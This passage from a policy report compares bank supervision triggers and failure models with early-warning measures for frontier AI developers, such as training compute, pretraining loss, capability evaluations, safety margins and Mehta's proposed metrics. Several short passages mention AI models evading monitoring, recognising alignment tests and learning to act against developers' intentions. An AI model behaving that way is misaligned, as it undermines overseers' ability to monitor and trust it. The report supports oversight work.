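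The main difficulty is choosing the measure. Kupiec (2016), in *Fixing prompt corrective action*, recommended a ratio based on nonperforming assets as an early warning for US banks. That suits a crisis like the one in 2007–10, when property loans went bad. It would have been little use at Silicon Valley Bank, where the hidden losses were largely on bonds. A limit on growth would have caught both 2023 failures, but GAO's comparison with a median does not show how many sound banks had grown as quickly. Management quality matters in nearly every failure, but assessing it takes judgement, which supervisors could use to delay. The experts in GAO's 2011 survey cautioned that the success of any of these options would depend on its details.

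A government could instead tell supervisors when to escalate a problem, without writing the trigger into law. In August 2023 the FDIC began requiring its examiners to consider escalating any concern that a bank had left uncorrected by the end of an examination cycle. Under this rule, examiners would have had to consider escalating concerns at Signature Bank as early as 2019, but they could still have decided against it. FDIC officials told GAO that they planned to make escalation the expected response.

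Bank supervisors generally agreed in 2011 to consider additional triggers. As of February 2026, Congress had not acted on GAO's later recommendation. In August, more than three years after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve told GAO that it was still evaluating its procedures for escalating concerns.

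## Choosing what to measure at AI developers

A regulator could measure risk at several points between the training of an AI model and serious harm. The developer first commits computing power and data. The model then gains abilities, some of them dangerous, and the developer's safeguards against these may be strong or weak. Finally, someone may misuse or steal the model, or it may do damage that its operators did not intend. As with banks, measuring earlier gives the regulator more time to act but less certainty that harm will follow.

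| Measure | What it warns of | How early | How often | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A model that may be more capable than earlier ones | Before training starts | Once per training run | Better algorithms and training methods |
| Pretraining loss | A stronger model after the first stage of training | During training | Continuously during a run | Gains from later training, and which abilities improved |
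| Capability evaluations | A particular dangerous ability | Once some version of the model exists | At set stages, or about every six months | Abilities that testers fail to draw out |
| Length of tasks completed | Models that can work for long periods without help | Once some version of the model exists | With each major model | The difficulty of real, untidy work |
| Security, monitoring and resistance to misuse | Theft, unnoticed misbehavior and misuse | Before harm, if testing comes before use | Daily for monitoring records, less often for audits | Weaknesses nobody has found |
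| Incidents and confirmed misuse | More harm of the same kind | After a harm or a near miss | As they happen | Harm that nobody notices or reports |

An AI developer's model capabilities are comparable to a bank's assets, and its safeguards, such as security and monitoring, to the bank's capital. Two developers with equally capable models can therefore pose very different risks if their safeguards differ. A schedule that measured only capability would miss this difference, much as a banking law would if it counted a bank's loans and ignored its capital.

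### Training compute and pretraining loss

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Developers plan it in advance, so a regulator could know the figure before training starts. But Caputo (2025) pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that AI laws in the US, Europe and China largely assumed that more capable models would come from larger training runs. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as having models reason at length before they answer.

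In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes a federal law covering developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations of compute and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy, because better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less compute. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer could match this year's 10²⁶-operation model next year with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations and stay below the compute threshold. Compute is therefore a reasonable way to decide which developers a schedule covers, as ARI proposes, but a poor way to decide which level they are on.

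Pretraining loss is a closer measure of what the compute has achieved. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Its loss on a test text is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and better models have lower values of both. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

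A developer can watch the loss fall during pretraining, before the second stage, reinforcement learning, teaches the model to solve problems and write code. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and suggested using perplexity in shared safety standards. Under this proposal, developers would agree on limits and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

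The evaluation group METR analyzed OpenAI's figures two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI had measured these losses on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell about 2 percent a year before the change and about 14 percent a year after it. The speedup ranges from four to ten times depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

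Loss has a poor record as a warning, though it looks like the kind of early reading that bank supervisors lacked. Two indexes that combine many capability tests, one from METR and one from the research group Epoch AI, show no break in 2026 to match the one in loss. Before that, loss had barely moved while abilities grew. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that OpenAI's pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures by April 2026 and attributed it to reasoning models, whose rise a regulator relying on loss would have missed.

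Individual models show the same mismatch. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026). A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that such a limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to teach models to act against their developers' intentions.

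METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use long outputs, so a model can improve by reasoning better in its written output while its loss stays the same. The sudden fall in loss in 2026 may also have been a one-off. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, a trend test like the one for US life insurers would have treated a burst of catching up as a lasting trend. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, but the two companies' figures come from different data, so they are not directly comparable.

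Even a perfectly measured loss would be hard to turn into a trigger, because nobody knows which loss corresponds to which danger. When a bank's tangible equity falls to 2 percent of its assets, the supervisor knows that a further fall of that size in the value of those assets will wipe out its owners. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that Pachocki acknowledged this problem, along with the difficulty of comparing companies. They would still support a limit, mainly because they think AI progress should slow down now, whatever the exact danger level. A regulator who wants to match restrictions to risk could instead use loss to decide when to test. If loss fell sharply during a training run, the regulator could require the developer to complete full capability evaluations before its staff use the model, much as US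 insurance regulators use financial ratios to choose which companies to examine.

### Do capability evaluations come early enough?

A developer that tests a model before release can withhold it if the results are alarming. But the company's staff may already be using the model by then, and many harms could begin inside the company.

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on March 1, gives it to its engineers the same day, and plans to release it on June 1. On April 20, its testers confirm that the model can break into well-defended networks. No customer could have misused the model yet, but engineers began connecting it to the company's own systems seven weeks earlier. In that time, the model could have damaged those systems, or someone could have stolen it.

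ARI writes that there is already evidence of internal models reaching dangerous thresholds before the public had access. Testing can also be dangerous. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), another LessWrong post, says that a breach of OpenAI's infrastructure on July 19 took place during an evaluation called ExploitGym.

Safety frameworks differ on when testing must happen. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks that 12 companies had published by December 2025. Google DeepMind promised a risk assessment for a new model's first external release, though it might run some tests as soon as a training stage ended. OpenAI's framework also covered agents meant only for internal use if they were a substantial advance. Microsoft's tests began during pretraining. Some companies have since changed their frameworks, including Anthropic, which rewrote its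 own in February 2026.

Government rules also focus mostly on release. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for lighter tests at suitable points throughout a model's life and a full assessment at least before the model goes on the market. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. A quarterly summary could reach the state well after the events in the example above. To give early warning of internal harm, a schedule would have to require tests on unfinished versions of a model and a final result before staff can use the model widely.

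Models can also become more dangerous after testing. Users find better prompts and connect a model to new tools, and developers keep training it. OpenAI's framework therefore treated any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on a model's abilities. Microsoft planned to repeat its initial tests at least every six months, and signatories of the EU code must update their reports on their most capable models at least that often. Six months is a long time at the current pace. By gw's estimate, OpenAI went from the first model of its 2026 pretraining revival to GPT-6.2 in five or six months. Because the pace keeps changing, a testing schedule based on both time and progress is better suited to the industry. Naver, a South Korean company, planned to test every three months, or sooner if performance had grown sixfold.

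Another approach is to measure the length of tasks that a model can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. This is easier for a legislator to understand than a test score, and it tracks how long a model can work without supervision. But test tasks tend to be tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths estimated from benchmark scores with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A model with an estimated task length of 33 hours might therefore complete actual research tasks at OpenAI of only about one hour at the same success rate.

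Research summaries in METR's *Notes* also report that maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests on a common coding benchmark. Task-length triggers could therefore raise false alarms about dangers that require long, untidy work. The gap between passing tests and doing usable work may be smaller for hacking, where a program can often check whether an attack has succeeded. METR is also having trouble keeping its own tests up to date with AI abilities, which the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes as "getting harder to measure."

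### Early-warning thresholds and safety margins

An early-warning threshold is a test result below the level that a developer or regulator considers dangerous. It gives the developer time to prepare safeguards before a model reaches that level. The safety margin between the threshold and the dangerous level should cover progress until the next test, progress while the developer prepares, and abilities that the test failed to draw out.

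Suppose the danger level is a 60 percent success rate on a set of cyberattack tasks, and new models' scores rise by 3 percentage points a month. The developer tests every three months and needs two months to tighten security. Better prompts and tools might add 5 points to any result.

- Margin: 3 × (3 + 2) + 5 = 20 points
- Early-warning threshold: 60 − 20 = 40 percent

A model that scores just under 40 percent in one test could reach almost 49 percent by the next and 55 percent by the time security is ready, or 60 percent with better prompts and tools. But if progress doubles to 6 points a month, the margin must grow to 35 points and the threshold must fall to 25 percent. If the developer kept the old threshold, a model could score just under 40 percent in one test and almost 58 percent in the next. With better prompts and tools, it would be over the danger level before the developer had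 started to prepare. Margins should therefore depend on the recent rate of progress, and regulators would need to revise them when that rate changes.

AI developers have used several versions of this idea in their frameworks. Microsoft ran a light "leading indicator" test first, then tested more deeply any model that showed frontier abilities. Magic, a company that develops coding models, set a threshold of 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a public programming test. If a model passed that threshold, the company would have to build a full set of dangerous-capability tests before much further development. G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, presumed a model safe if it did worse on relevant public benchmarks than another company's model that evaluators had already found to be below the threshold. This saves work, but it fails if the model is unusually good at something the public benchmarks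 do not cover.

Google DeepMind has set alert thresholds below its critical capability levels. In 2025, its Gemini 2.5 Pro model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level.

The EU code requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and to set a safety margin that allows for the limits of testing and for later gains in capability. If a developer can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, it must act before proceeding. This goes further than section 38, which mostly applies only after a bank's capital has fallen below a threshold. But the developer chooses the tiers and makes the forecast, so two companies could set very different margins for the same risk.

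### Safeguards and incidents

A regulator could measure safeguards directly by asking how many people can copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), what share of the model's actions the developer monitors, or how long expert testers need to get around its refusals. These measures can worsen suddenly, for example when someone publishes a new way to bypass the refusals or a team starts using a model outside the monitoring system. They can serve as leading indicators if the developer has to report them before it widens access.

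Even high monitoring coverage can leave a serious gap. If a developer monitors 99 percent of the million actions its agents take each day, 10,000 still go unwatched, and these may include the ones with the most access. Coverage also does not measure whether monitoring would catch a model that tried to avoid it. 凤凰网科技 reports that Kaplan proposes tracking models' ability to evade monitoring, as well as their overall ability after training and how much AI speeds up AI research.

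ARI also wants to track the automation of research. Developers would file confidential quarterly reports on it and report any material change within four business days. Faster research is an early sign that scores may soon rise faster and that existing safety margins may be too thin, though it does no harm in itself.

Incidents and confirmed misuse are lagging indicators for the developer where they happen, but can be leading indicators for other developers. If attackers find a way around one company's safeguards, models with a similar design may have the same weakness. Incidents also produce fewer false alarms than forecasts, because something has already gone wrong. A regulator could reasonably impose temporary restrictions after one serious near miss. A count of incidents would be a worse trigger, because a company finds more incidents when it looks for them more carefully.

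### Mehta's three metrics

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) combines several of these measures in a proposal based on Basel III, the international bank capital standards that regulators wrote after the 2007–09 crisis. The proposal covers models that developers use internally and would start as a voluntary pilot. Developers, outside testers and government evaluators would report dangerous abilities, signs of lost control, security breaches and hidden flaws to a government clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would pass each report to a group of experts with a response already planned. Three metrics would determine how tightly the developer had to control each model.

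Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute, A is its autonomy, and R is its reach, the share of users and other systems it could affect. Both A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry so far. A model with no outside connections would score close to zero, so Mehta sets a small minimum for the reach of highly capable models.

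Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measures how thoroughly experts have tried to make the model misbehave:

CRTH = sum of (hours × independence × access)

The independence weight is at most 1. The access weight is 1.0 for testers who can examine the model's internals, 0.7 for those who can retrain it, 0.4 for those with a faster outside connection, and 0.2 for those with an ordinary one. Mehta calls the access weights placeholders.

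The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a model keeps to its safety rules under hostile prompts and during long tasks. Mehta gives no formula for combining the results. The score also relies on models behaving in tests as they do elsewhere, but METR's *Notes* reports that recent models increasingly recognize tests of their alignment.

Mehta applies the metrics to a hypothetical Model X, which about 400 researchers at a leading developer use as an internal agent. Its training compute is 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Its autonomy is 0.70, but could plausibly be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.85 because the developer has disclosed only part of what the model can access. Its reach is 0.15 (range 0.10 to 0.25) because it writes to a software pipeline that feeds the company's products.

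- Best estimate: 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵
- Conservative estimate: 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4 × 10²⁵

In the example, the top tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵ and a model's tier depends on its conservative estimate, so Model X falls into the top tier. The rule is meant to penalize secrecy, and Mehta attributes the result to the developer's partial disclosure. But full disclosure of the model's autonomy might not have helped. With autonomy fixed at 0.70 and reach still at 0.25, ECAR would be 5.25 × 10²⁵, which is also in the top tier. To reach a lower tier, the developer would have to narrow the uncertainty about the model's reach.

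| Testers of Model X | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The top tier requires 1,000 weighted hours and an ARS of at least 0.75. Model X has 588 hours and an ARS of 0.62, so it fails both tests. The developer must block the model from sending data to destinations outside an approved list, and must stop it from writing to the software pipeline until an independent audit. The developer may not add users or tools, and must pay for an independent evaluation before anyone reconsiders the model's tier.

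The developer could make up the missing 412 weighted hours with about 1,370 hours of work by its own team, which ten full-time testers could do in less than four weeks. A safety institute with full access would need only 412 hours. But the metric measures effort rather than what the testers found, so it works only alongside ARS or the capability evaluations.

The relative scale for autonomy and reach is a more serious weakness. If another company built an agent twice as autonomous as any before it, Model X's autonomy score would drop from 0.70 to 0.35, and the top of its range from 0.85 to 0.425. Its conservative ECAR would halve to 3.2 × 10²⁵ and leave the top tier, although Model X had not changed. Mehta argues that the scale should move with the industry, which makes sense for deciding which models deserve the most attention, but a schedule that triggers restrictions needs a fixed scale.

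The proposal combines slow and fast triggers. The basic requirements depend on trailing averages of three metrics, taken over a few weeks to a few quarters, so a company gains little by improving its figures for a single day. None of the metrics directly measures a specific dangerous ability, so Mehta would also allow restrictions to tighten immediately if a capability evaluation crosses a preset threshold.

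Requirements would also rise across the industry when progress speeds up and relax when it slows. A Capability Surge Index would track growth in leading developers' combined ECAR, evaluation results, and trends in tests of AI agents. The coordinator would have to respond publicly to the index but could choose the response. Mehta argues that rules that loosen in quiet periods are more likely to survive politically. However, a pause in progress does not make existing models less capable, so there is little safety reason to loosen the controls on them.

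### No balance sheet to audit

Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banking fails in several places. An auditor can calculate a bank's capital by checking its assets and debts against contracts and payments, but no accounting equation ties a model's capability to anything an auditor can count. AI developers also have no trading partners who constantly reprice their risk. A model's abilities can change within weeks, whereas credit booms last for years. And no central bank can step in with emergency money if a dangerous model spreads.

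Mehta also concedes that the metrics are estimates built on other estimates and could create false confidence by looking more rigorous than they are. The proposal's two US agencies, one responsible for export controls and the other for AI standards, have no power to require incident reports or enforce the rules. Mehta would address these problems by testing the metrics in a pilot before anyone relied on them.

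The lack of an accounting equation matters less than it may seem, because books can balance and still be wrong. In the earlier example, a bank with unreported loan losses showed 6 percent capital when the true figure was about 1.5 percent. Bank supervisors do, however, have a record of how wrong such figures turned out to be, because bad loans eventually default and failed banks' assets eventually sell. AI regulators have few serious incidents to check their metrics against. The pilot would rely on simulated emergencies, such as the theft of a model by an insider, and would measure how quickly people responded. These exercises could show whether reports reach the right experts in time, but not whether an ECAR of 5 × 10²⁵ is anywhere near the point where a model becomes dangerous.

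## Setting trigger levels: false alarms and missed failures

Any trigger level will produce some mistakes. One that catches weak banks early will also restrict some sound banks, while one that spares the sound banks will miss some failing ones. In its 2011 report, GAO wrote that the right balance depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. The cost of false alarms can include money spent by banks that never reach the trigger but want to stay away from it.

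### GAO's model of bank failures

GAO's model compared each bank that failed in 2006–10 with two similar survivors in the same state. The model had five indicators: capital, earnings, bad loans, securities that a bank can sell quickly, and large certificates of deposit, which depositors tend to withdraw in a crisis. It was a logit model, which multiplies each indicator *x* by a coefficient *b* and adds up the results to get the logarithm of the odds of failure:

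ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₅x₅

GAO estimated the coefficients separately for failure within about one year and within about two. They imply the following changes in the odds of failure.

| One more percentage point of | Odds of failure within a year | Odds of failure within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Capital to assets | down 31% | down 8% |
| Earnings to assets | down 37% | down 49% |
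| Bad loans to assets | up 32% | up 53% |

Capital matters much less in the two-year model than in the one-year model, while earnings and bad loans matter more, as one would expect if capital is a lagging indicator. But the two-year model is less accurate, with a fit of 0.22 on a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (perfect), compared with 0.47 for the one-year model.

A bank with average figures in early 2008 had about a 2.8 percent chance of failing over the next year. An increase of one standard deviation in bad loans raised that to about 7.8 percent. GAO also tested how concentrated a bank's lending was in a few sectors, and a one-standard-deviation increase raised the chance to 3.7 percent.

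In early 2008, the banks that later failed without entering PCA's lower categories had an average predicted risk of about 20 percent, compared with about 3 percent for healthy banks. Examiners' overall ratings separated the two groups less clearly, averaging 2.13 and 1.75 on the five-point scale. Supervisors generally treat ratings of 1 and 2 as healthy.

GAO tested the model on the same banks it had used to fit the model, which usually overstates a model's accuracy. However, GAO took the five indicators from studies of earlier failures, so their success in a new crisis is partly an independent test.

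A bigger problem for anyone setting a trigger is that the sample had two survivors for each failed bank, while survivors were far more common in the industry as a whole. If survivors outnumbered failures by 20 to 1, an uncorrected predicted risk of 20 percent (odds of 1 to 4) would mean a true risk of about 2.4 percent (odds of 1 to 40). The model would still rank banks in the right order, so supervisors could use it to choose which ones to examine. But to decide when to restrict a bank, they need probabilities that match how often banks fail.

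### When acting is worth the cost

Let *p* be the chance that a bank fails, *L* the loss if it does, *c* the cost of acting, and *e* the share of the loss that acting prevents.

- Expected cost of doing nothing: pL
- Expected cost of acting: c + p(1 − e)L

Acting is cheaper when c is less than peL, so the supervisor should act when

p > c / (eL)

Failed banks cost the insurer about 28 percent of their assets in 2007–10. If, for illustration, acting costs 1 percent of a bank's assets and prevents a quarter of that loss, the trigger level is a failure probability of 0.01 / (0.25 × 0.28), or about 14 percent.

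Suppose an industry has 1,000 banks with $100 million in assets each, and 20 of them will fail. Acting on a bank costs $1 million and saves $7 million if the bank would have failed. The supervisor can set the trigger at a high, medium or low predicted risk.

| Predicted risk needed to act | Failing banks caught | Sound banks restricted | Savings | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 2 | $28 million | $6 million | $22 million |
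| Medium | 10 | 20 | $70 million | $30 million | $40 million |
| Low | 16 | 98 | $112 million | $114 million | −$2 million |

The medium trigger is best, although two-thirds of the banks it restricts are sound and it misses half the failures. Lowering it would restrict another 84 banks, of which only 6, or about 7 percent, would fail. That is half the failure rate at which intervention becomes worthwhile.

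The formula also gives a reason to have several trigger levels. An extra examination that costs 0.05 percent of assets and averts 5 percent of the loss from a failure is worthwhile once the chance of failure exceeds 3.6 percent. Closing a sound bank by mistake costs much more, so closure requires much stronger evidence that the bank will fail.

### Why late action is worth less

If acting averts only 5 percent of the loss instead of 25, the trigger level rises from about 14 percent to about 71 percent. If acting averts less than about 3.6 percent of the loss, it would not be worth its cost even if failure were certain.

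The share of losses a supervisor can prevent falls with time, because it can prevent only losses that have not happened yet. Suppose a growing bank has already made 75 percent of the loans that will ruin it. Ordering it to stop growing now could prevent about 25 percent of the loss. A year later, when the bank has made 95 percent of those loans, the same order could prevent only about 5 percent.

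Waiting may not be justified even though it makes the prediction more accurate. Suppose 100 of the $100 million banks each have a 20 percent chance of failing. Restricting all of them now costs $100 million and saves $140 million, for a net gain of $40 million. If the supervisor waits a year and then knows exactly which 20 will fail, restricting only those costs $20 million and saves $28 million, for a net gain of $8 million.

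Estimates of the share of the loss that early action saves vary widely. GAO's estimates of the saving from PCA equal about 4 to 11 percent of the typical loss, but they are not statistically significant and leave out any banks that PCA rescued. If acting still costs 1 percent of assets, the trigger level would be about 91 percent using the low estimate and 31 percent using the high one.

In *When time is not on our side* (2017), Cole and White studied 433 banks that closed between 2007 and 2014 and estimated that delay had cost up to $18.5 billion, or 37 percent of the total cost of the closures. According to Florida Atlantic University, the banks had crossed Cole and White's proposed 2 percent closure thresholds an average of 12 to 18 months before they closed. A share of 37 percent would lower the trigger level to about 10 percent if acting still cost only 1 percent of assets. But Cole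 and White proposed closing banks, which costs more than restricting them. Every bank in their study also eventually closed, so the $18.5 billion estimate does not account for sound banks that the same thresholds would have shut.

### What AI can supply for each term

GAO could fit its model to hundreds of bank failures. AI regulators have no comparable record of catastrophes, and the absence of catastrophes so far is only limited evidence that the risk is low. If 30 frontier models had each been in use for a year without a catastrophe, the annual chance of one per model could still be as high as about 10 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That estimate also assumes that the models' risks are independent and equal, although new models are usually more capable than old ones.

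Expert judgement is one substitute. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society. On average, experts who rated dangerous AI capabilities gave them a 21.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years under existing practices, and a 12 percent chance if governments and companies made pragmatic efforts to reduce the risk.

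Those answers imply that the efforts would avert about 44 percent of the danger. But the survey didn't define the efforts, so experts may have imagined different policies. Saeri and colleagues describe the probabilities as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies. They note that forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, but these used a stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths. Setting a trigger also requires an estimate of how much the danger rises when a particular developer's model scores ten points higher on a test, and neither source gives one.

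Definitions of the loss also differ. California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*). Suppose that delaying a model costs $100 million and averts a quarter of the expected loss. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe exceeds 40 percent for a $1 billion loss, or 0.4 percent for a $100 billion loss.

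A developer that delays a model loses business to competitors, while most of the benefit of the delay goes to other people. If it bears the whole cost of the delay but only a tenth of the $100 billion loss, it will set its trigger level at 4 percent instead of 0.4 percent. This is a reason not to let developers choose their own levels, even if their estimates of the danger are honest. Regulators would also find the cost of a delay hard to estimate. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is deep or harms are hard to quantify.

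The share of the loss that intervention prevents is easier to study, because testers can measure how often a safeguard stops a simulated attack. But that share can collapse suddenly. For example, once a thief has copied a model's weights, restricting the developer's own service does little to prevent misuse.

### Risk tolerances and capability thresholds

Other industries often start with a risk tolerance, the highest probability of a given harm that society will accept. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

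AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. No company stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, or documented how it had chosen that tolerance. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not state the highest probability of such harm it would accept.

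Few of the triggers were numerical either. Eight companies scored 10 percent or less on that criterion, and many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining them. OpenAI was more precise about AI that speeds up its own development. One of its thresholds was a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. No company set a numerical standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass a model's refusals. Stelling and colleagues judged written commitments, so a company's practice could be better or worse, and some companies have since revised their frameworks.

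Ziosi and colleagues object that a capability threshold leaves out much of what determines the risk, including who might misuse the model and how well potential victims can defend themselves. A model could pose little danger while hospitals' software is up to date and a great deal after attackers discover a flaw in it, with the same test score both times. Ziosi and colleagues also criticize judging a model by how much it adds to existing risk. If each new model is allowed to add 10 percent to the existing risk, ten models that all pass can raise it to about 2.6 times its original level.

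Capability thresholds still have the practical advantage that a developer can test a model against them today, while a probability of catastrophe would be largely guesswork. PCA's 2 percent closure level also did not come from a model of bank failures, but GAO could later check it against what happened to hundreds of banks.

### Building an estimate from scenarios

Nuclear engineers had a similar problem because they could not wait for enough meltdowns to estimate how often they occur. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke an accident into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each, and combined them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adapts this approach to AI. Experts individually estimate how each level of capability would change the steps of an attack, then estimate again after discussion. They practice making calibrated estimates, and experienced forecasters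 question their reasoning.

Suppose criminals attempt 200 attacks of a certain kind each year, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs $50 million. The expected loss is $200 million a year. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 300 and the success rate to 4 percent, the loss rises to $600 million. A restriction that averted a quarter of the extra $400 million would be worth up to $100 million a year. But if each of the three inputs could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the $600 million could be anything from $75 million to $4.8 billion.

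Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found weaknesses in every source of data for such models. Benchmarks can show that an ability exists, but they are poor evidence of how often anyone will use it to cause harm. Incident reports are incomplete and often omit what part AI played. As criminals adopt AI, it becomes harder to know how many attacks would have happened without it. Experts can fill some gaps, but they need data to calibrate their judgement.

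Jackson and colleagues compare scenarios with an alternative, the Bayesian network, which is a diagram of causes in which each factor's probability depends on the factors that lead to it. A network can include defences as well as attacks, and regulators can update it as evidence arrives, but it needs many more estimates than scenarios do. A factor with ten yes-or-no causes can require 1,024 separate probabilities.

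Regulators could at least check the early steps in these risk models, which happen much more often than catastrophes. If experts predict that an AI system will break into a realistic test network in 30 percent of attempts, testers can run 100 attempts and count the successes. This would show whether the experts are too confident about hacking, but not whether they are right about how many criminals would use the system or how much damage would follow.

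A regulator may not need a precise probability of catastrophe to set every trigger level. Suppose the annual chance of a $100 billion catastrophe at a developer is between 0.1 and 10 percent, and a restriction would avert a quarter of the expected loss. The restriction is then worth between $25 million and $2.5 billion a year. Extra testing that costs $10 million is worth its cost anywhere in that range, while a pause that costs $1 billion is worth it only if the chance exceeds 4 percent. The regulator can set early triggers for cheap measures on weak evidence. For a pause, legislators would have to decide how much risk to accept while experts still disagree about the size of the risk.

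## Manipulation of the measured figures by banks and in AI testing

A bank just below a trigger level can get back above it by raising capital or taking less risk, both of which are expensive, or by changing the figures it reports. Ordinary accounting already records losses late, and a bank that wants to avoid restrictions can lengthen the delay.

### How a bank can raise its ratio without becoming safer

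Suppose a bank applying the accounting rules fairly would report total capital of $68 million and risk-weighted assets of $700 million, a ratio of 9.7 percent. It needs 10 percent to count as well capitalized. Ignoring tax, any one of these steps would raise the reported ratio to about 10.1 percent.

| Method | Example | Effect on the bank's real position |
|---|---|---|
| Renewing a loan to a failing borrower | The bank lends the borrower $1 million to cover overdue payments, treats the loan as sound and avoids a $3 million provision | Worse, because it has lent more to a firm that may never repay |
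| Delaying a provision | It assumes that a property will regain its value and puts off a $3 million provision | None |
| Reclassifying securities | It moves mortgage securities into an account carried at cost before they lose $3 million in market value | None |
| Choosing a favorable risk model | It adopts a model that cuts its risk-weighted assets to $670 million | None |
| Timing asset sales | It sells a bond that has gained $3 million and keeps one that has lost $3 million | None |

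Only large banks with their supervisor's approval can use their own risk models, but any bank can try the other methods. An outsider can rarely prove manipulation from a single loan, since a manager who expects a borrower to recover may be right. Researchers have instead looked for banks whose figures become more flattering when their capital is low.

### Evidence from bank data

In 2011 the European Banking Authority, an EU regulator, unexpectedly raised capital requirements for some Portuguese banks but not others. In *When Losses Turn into Loans*, Blattner, Farinha and Rebelo (2023) used loan-by-loan records to detect losses that banks had underreported. The affected banks cut lending but shifted credit toward distressed firms on whose loans they had underreported losses. If a bank stops lending to such a firm, the firm may default, and the bank must then record the whole loss. An earlier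 version of the paper (Blattner, Farinha and Rebelo, 2017) found that the affected banks also hid more losses than before, which inflated their capital.

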